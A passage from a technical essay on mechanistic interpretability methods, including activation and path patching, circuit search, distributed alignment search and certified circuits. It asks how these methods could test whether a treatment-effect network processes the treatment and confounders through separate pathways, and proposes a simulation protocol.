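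A treatment usually has its own input, but many confounders don't. They may reach the network already blended with other sources, as when several laboratory values each reflect more than one underlying condition. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extended the condition to linear blends of this kind in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Overlap between the sources can lead the optimal code to mix variables it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

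### Where training starts

The range condition describes the best possible code, which training may never reach. The outcome also depends on the initial weights. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, discuss a task in which a network receives two stimuli and a cue for which one to report. If the output weights start out large, training hardly changes the random input weights, so each hidden unit responds to a random mixture of the two stimuli (lazy learning). If the output weights start out small, training changes the input weights too, and hidden units come to respond to a single stimulus (rich learning, or feature learning).

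Both networks solve the task, and the lazy one also has a kind of internal organization in its connections. Among the units that are active under one cue, the weights from the relevant stimulus are correlated with the weights to the output, so these units pass on that stimulus and not the other. A researcher who recorded only the activations would miss this and find only mixed units.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, found that initial weights also matter within feature learning. Earlier work had attributed specialization to the activation function, with sigmoidal networks specializing and ReLU networks not. By choosing the initial weights, they got a ReLU network that specialized and a sigmoidal one that didn't. To explain this, they analyzed a linear network with two hidden units and one output. For each unit, define the imbalance

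$$\lambda = h^2 - \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where h is its outgoing weight and w its list of incoming weights. (This λ has nothing to do with the earlier penalties.) Training leaves the imbalance unchanged, and a unit with a larger imbalance learns faster. If one unit finishes learning before the other has really started, it ends up doing all the work.

"Specialized" here means that one unit does all the computation while the other stays idle, not that each input has its own unit. With a single output, the active unit carries a weighted sum of all the inputs. In the running example, the specialized solution would be the one-unit network that computes 2A + 3W in a single step, which mixes the inputs completely. Jarvis and colleagues did get better separation of distinct factors in an autoencoder trained on images of colored shapes, by making the initial weights smaller in the early layers and larger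 in the last. The reconstruction error stayed about the same, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the difference.

The two papers seem to conflict on which initial weights promote feature learning. Ostojic and Fusi associate large output weights with lazy learning, while Jarvis and colleagues cite work in which output weights that are large relative to the input weights promote feature learning. The first claim may be about the overall scale of the weights and the second about the balance between layers. I don't think either gives a reliable rule for a network with many layers and default settings.

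Feature learning can also favor sharing. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, trained ReLU networks to list the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others were specific to one. The networks developed groups of units that were each active in two contexts, though they could have developed a separate group for each context. Each group produced errors that other groups canceled. The analysis shows that this arrangement reduces the training error fastest, because units that are active in more contexts receive more training. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened the tendency to share units.

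A treatment that changes how the covariates affect the outcome is a bit like a context with two values. The baseline prediction, m(W), is the same for treated and untreated subjects, so a network would likely benefit from reusing units across the two groups. This would be a sensible form of mixing, since the tree models described earlier did worst when nothing was shared.

### From efficient codes to effect estimates

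The range condition is hard to apply to effect estimation mainly because it assumes the network must preserve every source. A network that predicts a single outcome only has to preserve the combination of A and W that affects it, so weight decay favors mixing them even when positivity holds.

To compute 2A in a unit of its own, the incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 2. Their sum of squares is smallest, at 4, when each weight is √2. Computing 3W in a separate unit adds at least 6, for a total of 10. A single unit that carries the whole sum needs only 2√(2² + 3²), or about 7.2. Minimizing the sum of squares therefore favors the shared unit, as Braun and colleagues' theorem also implies for linear networks with one output. If the treatment effect varies with W, the network needs at least one shared hidden unit anyway, as Tsang and colleagues proved.

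Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, reach a compatible result for classifiers. They assume that the log-odds of the labels are linear in a set of underlying variables. If the network has enough units, the part of the optimal representation that affects the prediction is also linear in those variables, but each unit may carry any mixture of them. To get one variable per unit, they need non-negative activations, a preference for low activity, and exactly as many units as variables. In their simulations, ReLU networks trained on sparse, non-negative variables slowly learned to represent one variable per unit, while networks without the final ReLU kept mixing variables within units.

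Their theorem also needs more classes than variables, so that the labels depend on each variable in a different way. An outcome such as recovery has only two classes, so its log-odds depend on a single weighted sum. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect separate units for A and W in a network that predicts recovery.

Separation is more likely in a network that predicts several outcomes. If a drug mainly lowers blood pressure while age mainly affects kidney function, a network that predicts both has to keep two different combinations of A and W, from which it can recover each variable. The range condition is then a reasonable guide, at least if training also keeps activations small. For the usual network with one outcome, A among the inputs and some weight decay, it is safer to expect mixed units, however good the data are.

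## How to test for a pathway by intervening on the network

A network with mixed units can still have separate directions or separate contributions. A researcher can find out which kind of separation a trained network has by changing something inside it and measuring how the output's response to A and to W changes. Most of the methods for this come from research on language models, but they should be easier to use on a small effect-estimating network, where a researcher can test every part.

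### Swapping activations between two subjects

Activation patching needs a base run and a source run. If S is the set of units to patch, its effect is

$$s_S = f(\text{base, with } S \text{ taken from source}) - f(\text{base})$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reverses the subtraction and allows any performance measure in place of f. For effect estimation, the predicted outcome is the natural choice.

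To test for separate pathways, the researcher uses one pair of subjects who differ only in A and another pair who differ only in W. Starting from A = 0 and W = 0, the split and mixed networks from earlier respond like this:

| Network | Input that differs | Whole layer patched | h₁ patched | h₂ patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Split | W | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed | A | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
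| Mixed | W | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A set of units counts as the treatment's pathway if patching it reproduces the whole effect of A and none of the effect of W. This tests for separation by units, the strictest kind. Barez and colleagues suggest a specificity score, which here is the size of a unit's effect for one input divided by the sum of its effects for both. Each unit in the split network scores 1 for its own input. Both units in the mixed network score 0.5, which means each unit's effects for A and W are equal in size.

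The pairs have to be artificial. As Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the choice of source input largely defines what the experiment measures. In the running example, treated subjects usually have W = 1 and untreated ones usually have W = 0, so if the researcher instead patched the whole layer from a random treated subject into a random untreated one, the output would rise by 3.8 on average. The experiment would be confounded in the same way as the plain comparison of the two groups.

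The result of a patch also depends on which run receives it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish between restoring a signal to a run that lacks it, which tests whether a part is sufficient, and removing the signal from a run that has it, which tests whether the part is necessary. The two tests give different results when a network has a backup. Suppose units h₁ and h₂ both carry A, and the next layer computes 2 − 2 ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂). Patching either unit from a treated subject into an untreated one gives the full effect of 2. Patching either unit from an untreated subject into a treated one changes nothing, because the other unit is enough to produce the full effect.

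### Patching one connection at a time

A unit that carries A may send it to several places. Path patching changes the signal on a single connection, from unit i to unit j, and leaves unit i's other connections alone:

$$s_{ij} = f(\text{base, with the signal from } i \text{ to } j \text{ taken from source}) - f(\text{base})$$

The researcher recomputes unit j using unit i's value from the source run and base values for everything else, then inserts the result into a new base run. Geiger and colleagues describe this as one patch nested inside another.

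This shows how much of the treatment's effect passes through the place where the pathways meet. Take a network whose first layer keeps A and W in separate units, a and w. Its second layer has the units u = ReLU(a), v = ReLU(w) and m = ReLU(a + w − 1), and its output is 2u + 3v + 2m. This is the earlier function with an interaction, 2A + 3W + 2AW, computed in two steps. Changing A from 0 to 1 has these effects:

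| Signal patched | Effect when W = 0 | Effect when W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of a's output | 2 | 4 |
| a to u | 2 | 2 |
| a to m | 0 | 2 |

For subjects with W = 1, half the treatment's effect goes through m, the shared unit. For subjects with W = 0, none of it does, so a researcher who used only those subjects would conclude that the pathways are separate. Patching a itself would not have revealed how the effect divides between the two routes, because the change passes through both at once.

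A positive result shows that a particular connection carries one input's effect for the subjects tested. This is evidence about whether the inputs use separate weights and about the layer where their pathways meet. Conan's tracing, by contrast, did not measure effects on the output.

Two adjacent layers of 100 units have 10,000 connections, and testing each one takes a separate run for every pair of subjects. That is manageable for a small network on tabular data but much too slow for large language models, so researchers have automated the search.

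### Searching for a circuit automatically

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) repeats path patching across the whole network. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Start at the output and list the connections that lead into it.
2. Patch each connection with its value from the source run and measure the change in the output.
3. Delete the connection if the change is smaller than a threshold τ. Otherwise, keep it and continue to the connections that feed it.
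4. Stop at the inputs. The remaining connections are the circuit.

Running ACDC once with pairs that differ in A and once with pairs that differ in W gives two circuits to compare, but the comparison can be misleading. In the mixed network with τ = 1, ACDC keeps h₁ and deletes h₂ both times, because patching h₂ changes the output by only 0.5. The two circuits give A and W the same effect of 2.5, when the true effects are 2 for A and 3 for W, because h₂ is the unit that makes the effects differ. With τ = 0.4, ACDC would have kept both units.

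Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{ij}} \times (h_{ij}^{\text{source}} - h_{ij}^{\text{base}})$$

where hᵢⱼ is the signal on the connection and the gradient comes from the base run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. The price is that the estimate assumes a straight line, and a ReLU has a kink. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3A − 1) and feeds directly into the output with a weight of 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2. If the base is A = 0, the unit is off, its slope is 0, and EAP estimates no effect. If the base is A = 1, the slope is 3, and EAP estimates an effect of size 3.

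A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. With A at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the average slope is 2.4, and with more points it approaches the correct value of 2. Other methods learn a mask over the connections, much like the masks over weights described earlier.

All these searches can find only separate units or connections, not separate directions. A circuit passes a sufficiency test if it reproduces the network's response to one input while the rest of the network is set to values from other runs. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behavior and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

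Bayat Makou and colleagues add two checks. The first is to keep only the connections that the search selected. When they instead kept every outgoing connection of a selected unit, as many studies do, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. The second is a transfer test, which means trying a circuit found under one condition in the others. For effect estimation, the researcher would check whether the circuit found for A also reproduces the response to W.

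### Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

Patching and circuit search measure the size of an effect. A stricter approach is to write down in advance how the network is supposed to work, then check whether it responds to interventions as predicted. The hypothesis that A and W travel separately needs only three variables:

$$T = 2A, \qquad C = 3W, \qquad Y = T + C$$

T is the treatment's contribution, C is the confounder's, and Y is the node where they meet. The researcher also proposes an alignment, which states which part of the network corresponds to T and which to C. An interchange intervention then tests the model and the alignment together:

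1. Run the network on one source input and record the part aligned with T.
2. Run it on another source input and record the part aligned with C.
3. Insert both into a run on a base input and read the output.
4. In the small model, take T from the first source and C from the second, and compute Y.
5. Compare the two results.

If the network and the small model give matching results for every such intervention, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. When agreement is imperfect, Geiger and colleagues measure it with interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions on which the results match.

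In one test of the mixed network, T comes from the input A = 1, W = 0 and C comes from the input A = 0, W = 1. The small model predicts 2 + 3 = 5. The hidden activations are (1, 2) for the first input and (1, 0) for the second.

To swap directions, the researcher first rotates the coordinates:

$$y_A = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_W = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The first source gives y_A = 3/√2, and the second gives y_W = 1/√2. Rotating back gives h₁ = (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and h₂ = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The network's output is then 2.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 5, as predicted. Aligning T and C with single units fails:

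| Alignment | Activations after the swap | Output | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T in h₁, C in h₂ | (1, 0) | 3 | 5 |
| T in h₂, C in h₁ | (1, 2) | 2 | 5 |
| T in y_A, C in y_W | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |

There are 16 ways to choose the two sources. The alignment with directions is right on all 16, while each alignment with units is right on four (25%). In those four, both sources are the same input, so the swap reproduces an ordinary run. The test should leave such cases out, or at least report them separately.

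High accuracy on interchange interventions is stronger evidence than a successful ablation. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how. An interchange intervention shows that the aligned part takes the right values and that the rest of the network combines them correctly. The kind of separation this supports depends on the alignment, and here it is separation by directions.

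Interactions complicate the test. For Y = 2A + 3W + 2AW, the small model can set T = A and C = W and compute 2T + 3C + 2TC at the node where they meet. In the earlier network with three hidden units, suppose the researcher aligns T with h₁ and C with h₂, and starts from the base input A = 0, W = 0. Setting T and C to 1 in the small model gives 7, but making the matching change to h₁ and h₂ in the network gives 5, because h₃, which computes the product, keeps its base value of 0.

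No other linear alignment in that layer would work either. When a layer feeds directly into a weighted sum, the output after a swap is one term from the first source plus another from the second (and perhaps one from the base), so it cannot include an interaction between the sources. But in the deeper network used for path patching, swapping a and w in the first layer gives 7. The swap therefore has to be made before the inputs combine, and the layer at which the test starts to fail indicates where they do.

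With many covariates, C may also need to be more than one number. If the treatment effect varies, the meeting node needs both the prediction without treatment, m(W), and the effect, t(W), which can depend on different covariates.

### Searching for the directions

In the mixed network, the right rotation is easy to find from the weights. For larger networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). It freezes the network and uses gradient descent to learn a rotation R that makes interchange interventions succeed. For a continuous outcome, a suitable loss would be

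$$L(R) = \text{mean over pairs of sources of } \big(\text{output after the swap} - \text{output predicted by the small model}\big)^2$$

In the mixed network, a single angle determines R. At 0 degrees, which aligns T with h₁ and C with h₂, the loss over all 16 pairs of sources is 3.25. This equals the variance of the four outputs, so this alignment does no better than predicting their mean every time. At 45 degrees, the loss is 0.

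In larger layers, the researcher also has to decide how many dimensions T and C each get, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns these numbers. A leftover part can hold activity that belongs to neither variable, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small feed-forward ReLU network trained to determine whether the objects in two pairs matched in both pairs or in neither. The task has two natural intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does. The small model that DAS tried to match to the network computed both and then compared them. In the first hidden layer, the best learned rotation reached an accuracy of 100%, while a search through groups of units reached only 60%. DAS fell to 67% or less in the second layer and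 to about 50%, which is chance, in the third. We would expect this drop if the network had already combined the two answers by then, but DAS could also have missed a form of storage that no rotation captures.

Their other experiment is a warning for effect estimation. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Using DAS, they found a part of the network that seemed to represent the relation between the two words, again with 100% accuracy. A second rotation then split that part almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words. The network had stored the words side by side, not the relation between them.

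The same could happen with C. A subspace might pass the test because it holds age, weight and blood pressure separately, with the network adding up their contributions only later. Such a subspace would still separate the treatment from the confounders, but it would not be a single internal variable for the confounders' contribution. The second rotation can distinguish these cases. A flexible search can also succeed for uninteresting reasons, so its accuracy should be compared with the accuracy it reaches on untrained networks.

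### Which methods find known circuits

Comparing search methods requires networks whose circuits are known. Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer to implement a chosen circuit for the language task of working out who received something. They rated each method by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random connection in the circuit higher than a random one outside it. They also measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced GPT-2's behavior on the same task, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

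| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance from GPT-2's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP on whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Where a method needs replacement values, the rows use activations from other inputs. EAP-IG over activations recovered the known circuit best, and EAP-IG over inputs matched the models' behavior best on average across all tasks. Random scores should average 0.5 but averaged 0.44 over three attempts, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

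Exact patching, in the last row, matched GPT-2's behavior better than any other method in the table, yet it ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, since exact patching is slow, and that testing connections one by one may miss what happens when several change together. Only the second problem should matter in a small network.

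ACDC wasn't in that comparison, but *IBCircuit* (2026) compared it with other methods on circuits that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2. IBCircuit's own method did best on the task from the benchmark, but ACDC did better at recovering the circuit for comparing years. Circuits found by hand may be incomplete, so this is weaker evidence than a test on circuits built in on purpose.

A more basic problem is that the usual score for a circuit can prefer the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, built many equally sized variants of known circuits. They ranked them by the standard score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's when everything outside the circuit gets replacement values. They then checked how often each circuit gave the model's own answers on new inputs. The percentage of pairs that the score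 put in the wrong order depended heavily on the replacement values:

| Task | Values from other inputs | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who received something | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Comparing years | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Completing documentation for code | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Predicting an acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the check on new inputs also used values from other inputs. Even so, an error rate above 50% is a good reason to avoid zeros, which Conan used for ablation. Among circuits that real search methods produced, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs even with values from other inputs. Geng and colleagues think this happens partly because the circuit has to work in unfamiliar surroundings. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent errors, 96 of the errors reversed.

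Similarly, in the mixed network, patching h₁ alone from A = 1, W = 0 into A = 0, W = 0 gives activations of (1, 1), which no real input produces.

When Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding directions instead of circuits, DAS did best overall. In one language model, it located the representation of the correct answer's position in a multiple-choice task with up to 88% accuracy. But in the same model, it reached only 35% for the carried digit in two-digit addition, while a mask over ordinary units reached 43%. A low score like this could mean that the search failed or that the model does not add by carrying digits.

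None of these benchmarks includes a network that estimates treatment effects. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) may be the closest match in form. It searches for circuits unit by unit in a fully connected network with 31 units, but the task is recognizing digits. For effect estimation, it seems sensible to rank connections with EAP-IG, confirm the important ones by exact patching, use DAS for directions, and take replacement values from other subjects. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several measures of a circuit separately because they can disagree, and this is good practice here too.

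### A proposed protocol

The following proposed protocol combines these methods, but it is not an established procedure. It develops the experiment suggested earlier, in which A and the covariates both enter at the first layer.

**Data.** Simulate 10,000 subjects with ten independent, normally distributed covariates (mean 0, variance 1) and the outcome

$$Y = 2A + 3W_1 + W_2 + \delta A W_1 + \text{noise}$$

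The simulation can use δ = 0 for no interaction and δ = 2 for an interaction. The average treatment effect is 2 in both cases because W₁ averages 0. For each δ, one simulated data set has treatment assigned with probability σ(W₁), which makes W₁ a confounder, and another has it assigned by coin flip. With σ(W₁), nearly everyone's probability of treatment is between 0.05 and 0.95, so positivity is not a concern.

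For each of the four data sets, the experiment uses 20 networks trained from different random seeds, each with three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, a single output for Y and ordinary weight decay. A separate network fits the propensity score, so that damage to one function can't spread to the other. The experiment also includes untrained copies for comparison and a few networks whose wiring keeps A apart from the covariates until the last hidden layer. If the tests can't find separation in these specially wired networks, failing to find it in the others is weak evidence that it is absent. As a similar check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, confirmed by ablation in six of them that the two rules used different components, and then verified that their circuit search detected the difference.

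To find candidate pathways, the experimenter uses half of the held-out subjects to create pairs that differ only in A or only in W₁. In each hidden layer, the experimenter uses patching and EAP-IG to choose a set of units for A and a set for W₁, and uses DAS to choose a set of directions for each. The small model's prediction for DAS should be the network's own output for one subject's treatment combined with another subject's covariates. The test then measures how the network works, even if it fits the data badly.

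**Double dissociation.** On the other half, damage one pathway at a time by replacing its activations with those of a randomly chosen subject. Use the same replacement when A is set to 1 and when it is set to 0, and average over many replacements. Then measure the effect estimate and the response to W₁:

$$D_A = \text{mean of } f(1, W) - f(0, W)$$

$$D_W = \text{mean of } f(A, W \text{ with } W_1 \text{ raised by } 1) - f(A, W)$$

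For a network that fits the data perfectly and has fully separate pathways in the layer tested, the results should be:

| Interaction | Damaged pathway | D_A | Change in the effect per unit of W₁ | D_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| No | Treatment | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No | Confounder | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes | Treatment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Yes | Confounder | 2 | 0 | 0 |

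D_A should stay at 2 when the confounder's pathway is damaged, because the network learned its response to A while W₁ was available, and damage after training doesn't change that response. Retraining without W₁ would bias the estimate, as leaving out a confounder normally does. If A interacts with W₁, the average effect also stays the same after the damage, but the network no longer predicts who benefits most.

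D_A should be the estimate before any TMLE correction, because TMLE with correct propensity scores would bring the estimate back to about 2 and hide the damage. The corrected estimate is still worth reporting because it shows how much the damage would matter to an analyst.

**Scoring.** Saha and colleagues' score for double dissociation carries over with small changes. Divide each measure after damage by its value before damage, and call the result r. Subscripts show the measure, and parentheses show the damaged pathway:

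$$\text{score} = \min\big(1 - r_A(A),\; 1 - r_W(W)\big) - \max\big(|1 - r_W(A)|,\; |1 - r_A(W)|\big)$$

with negative values set to 0. The split network scores 1 for units. The mixed network scores 0 for units and 1 for directions.

If most seeds score high for units when there is no interaction, and the untrained copies don't, then training produces separate pathways in the strictest sense. If only directions score high, units mix the inputs but the layer still keeps them distinct. If directions score high only in the first layer, the evidence for separate pathways is weak, since random weights can produce the same result. Low scores from the second layer on would be evidence that training mixes the inputs.

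In data sets with an interaction, path patching can then show how much of the treatment's effect passes through shared units, and whether that share is similar across seeds. Comparing the confounded data sets with those where a coin flip assigns treatment isolates the role of confounding. Dorrell and colleagues' range condition gives no reason to expect more mixing when A and W₁ are merely correlated, so clearly lower scores in the confounded data would need an explanation other than an efficient code.

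## Whether a detected pathway is the only one

A set of units can pass all of these tests without being *the* pathway for the treatment. A different set might also have passed, and the search might have found that one instead with a slightly different sample of subjects. A flexible enough search can even find a passing set in a network that has learned nothing. Confounding also makes A and W correlated, so a tool meant for one can pick up the other.

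### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to find every explanation of a network instead of stopping at one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network is small enough for a computer to check every subnetwork.

They ran each subnetwork on its own and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations, and found about 536 on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

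In networks trained on a single logic gate, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, so adding a propensity head might also reduce the number slightly.

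Méloux and colleagues couldn't enumerate the circuits of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they enumerated those in its last few layers, which were only three units wide, and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. A single layer of 32 units, as in the proposed experiment, has more than four billion subsets. If the network's answer has some margin, small differences in output don't change it.

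*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found such alternatives in language models of one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to his enemy Scar. Setting 12 selected neurons to their values from the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common each did so on their own.

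Fewer alternative pathways should be able to produce a given effect estimate than a given choice between two answers, because many sets of units might push an answer past a threshold, but fewer will reproduce an effect of exactly 2.

Alternative pathways for A matter for separation when they overlap differently with the confounder's pathway. Suppose that either h₁ or h₂ alone can deliver the whole effect of A, while the effect of W needs both h₂ and h₃. If the search for A's pathway stops at h₁, the Jaccard index between the two pathways is 0. If it stops at h₂, the index is 1/2. The double dissociation in the proposed protocol is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires that damaging a pathway remove the effect. Damaging h₁ alone would leave some of A's effect in place, and damaging h₂ as well would disrupt W's effect.

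Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues point out that a non-unique explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behavior or lets someone control it. An analyst who only wants to confirm that the network responds to W needs one working pathway. But the claim that the network processes A and W separately is about the whole network, so it has to hold under the alternative explanations too.

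Choosing the smallest explanation didn't yield a unique one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different candidate. If uniqueness is essential, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different entities but give the same predictions.

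*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing interpretations requires accepting some non-uniqueness. An interpretation has to fix a level of description. If any level were allowed, two networks would count as equivalent whenever they computed the same function. The split and mixed networks would then be equivalent, and we could no longer ask whether their pathways are separate.

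### Circuits that change with the examples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), three members of the same group, measured how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it in GPT-2 and two versions of a larger language model. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples (random draws from the original examples, with replacement) and repeated the search on each. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, where 1 means identical circuits. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, giving an average of 0.80.

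Changing the search settings could matter even more. In the most extreme case for one task, a circuit of 10 connections had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the most typical circuit, which had 28, meaning they shared three connections. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could have been at most 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 connections. Yet both circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on roughly 20% of examples.

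Some of this instability comes from gradient approximations, which are unnecessary for a small network. But exact patching also gave variable results in GPT-2, where the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean effect.

Such variation can be real. In the two-layer network used earlier to explain path patching, the connection from a to m has an effect of 0 when W = 0 and 2 when W = 1. If half the subjects have W = 1, the average effect is 1. A search with a threshold of 1 would keep this connection in about half of all bootstrap samples and delete it in the rest, even though the network is unchanged. An unstable circuit therefore does not prove that several circuits are equally valid. More data or a better estimator can reduce instability, but if several circuits are equally valid, they would remain so even with unlimited data.

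Different circuits may also perform the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five language models for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using words of different frequencies. The average overlap (Jaccard index) between circuits ranged across models from 0.39 to 0.80 when the words had similar frequencies, and from 0.37 to 0.76 when the frequencies differed. Some connections appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band. But adding them to the connections shared by all the circuits helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The researchers call this phantom specialization.

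The equivalent mistake in effect estimation would be to find different treatment circuits for young and old patients and conclude that the network handles the treatment differently in each group. One could test that conclusion by trying each circuit on the other group's patients. The circuits may or may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found under different defensible analysis choices and reports that they were not functionally interchangeable.

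### What a stability guarantee covers

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy that works with any search method. The procedure deletes each example with probability p, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A unit or connection enters the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. If it is absent from more than that fraction, the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit. Units and connections that meet neither condition are also left out, but without a certificate.

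With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would be the same for any data set that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The default for image networks is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Raising p to 0.99 gives r = 59, the largest radius that Anani and colleagues report. For an analyst with 5,000 subjects, each run would then use only about 50 of them, and the guarantee would cover changes to about 1% of the data. A bootstrap sample typically leaves out 37%.

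The certified circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In an image network, they classified 95% of images correctly using 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits classified 83% correctly using 70%.

On a set of unusually hard images, the certified circuits scored 94%, while the full network scored 7%. Circuits that succeed where the network fails are a poor description of how it works. Each circuit was specific to one class and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit biased toward its own class would score well.

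The guarantee is also limited to one trained network and one search method. It may not hold if the network is retrained, and it doesn't rule out a second circuit that works equally well.

### When the alignment is too flexible

A search for directions can be too permissive in another way. DAS looks for a rotation that aligns parts of a layer with the variables of a hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search allows any reversible map instead of only a rotation, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

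The one-unit network that computes 2A + 3W shows why. Its activation is 0, 2, 3 or 5 for the four combinations of A and W, and A and W have no separate directions. With an idle second unit added, the layer has room for two variables, and a lookup table can translate each activation into values of A and W. Either value can then be swapped and the pair translated back into an activation. For example, taking A from the activation 2 and W from the activation 3 gives A = 1, W = 1, which translates back to 5, as the hypothesis of separate pathways predicts. That hypothesis passes every interchange intervention. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores W and whether A equals W, would also pass every one, because the four activations are enough to work out those values too.

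The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers.
5. The network solves the task.

A network that estimates effects could easily violate the second, because ReLU layers can discard information. The problem also appears in experiments. In one test, DAS had matched the first layer of a small network much better than the third. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the test with a nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network combined its inputs disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained copy of the network. In language models with random weights, they reached 100% accuracy in identifying who received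 something.

The main reply is that a perfect map may be an extreme form of overfitting, which new data should expose. When Sutter and colleagues tested their language-task maps on names not used in fitting, accuracy was low. The maps had passed an ordinary held-out test, so the test data must differ in kind from the fitting data. In the running example, one could fit the alignment without treated subjects who have W = 1. The lookup table would then have no entry for them, but in the mixed network the other three combinations of treatment and W are enough to determine the correct rotation, which also works on the fourth.

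Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model tested, linear maps matched the hypothesis almost perfectly only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This makes linearity look like a sensible restriction, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify it formally.

### Probes when A and W are correlated

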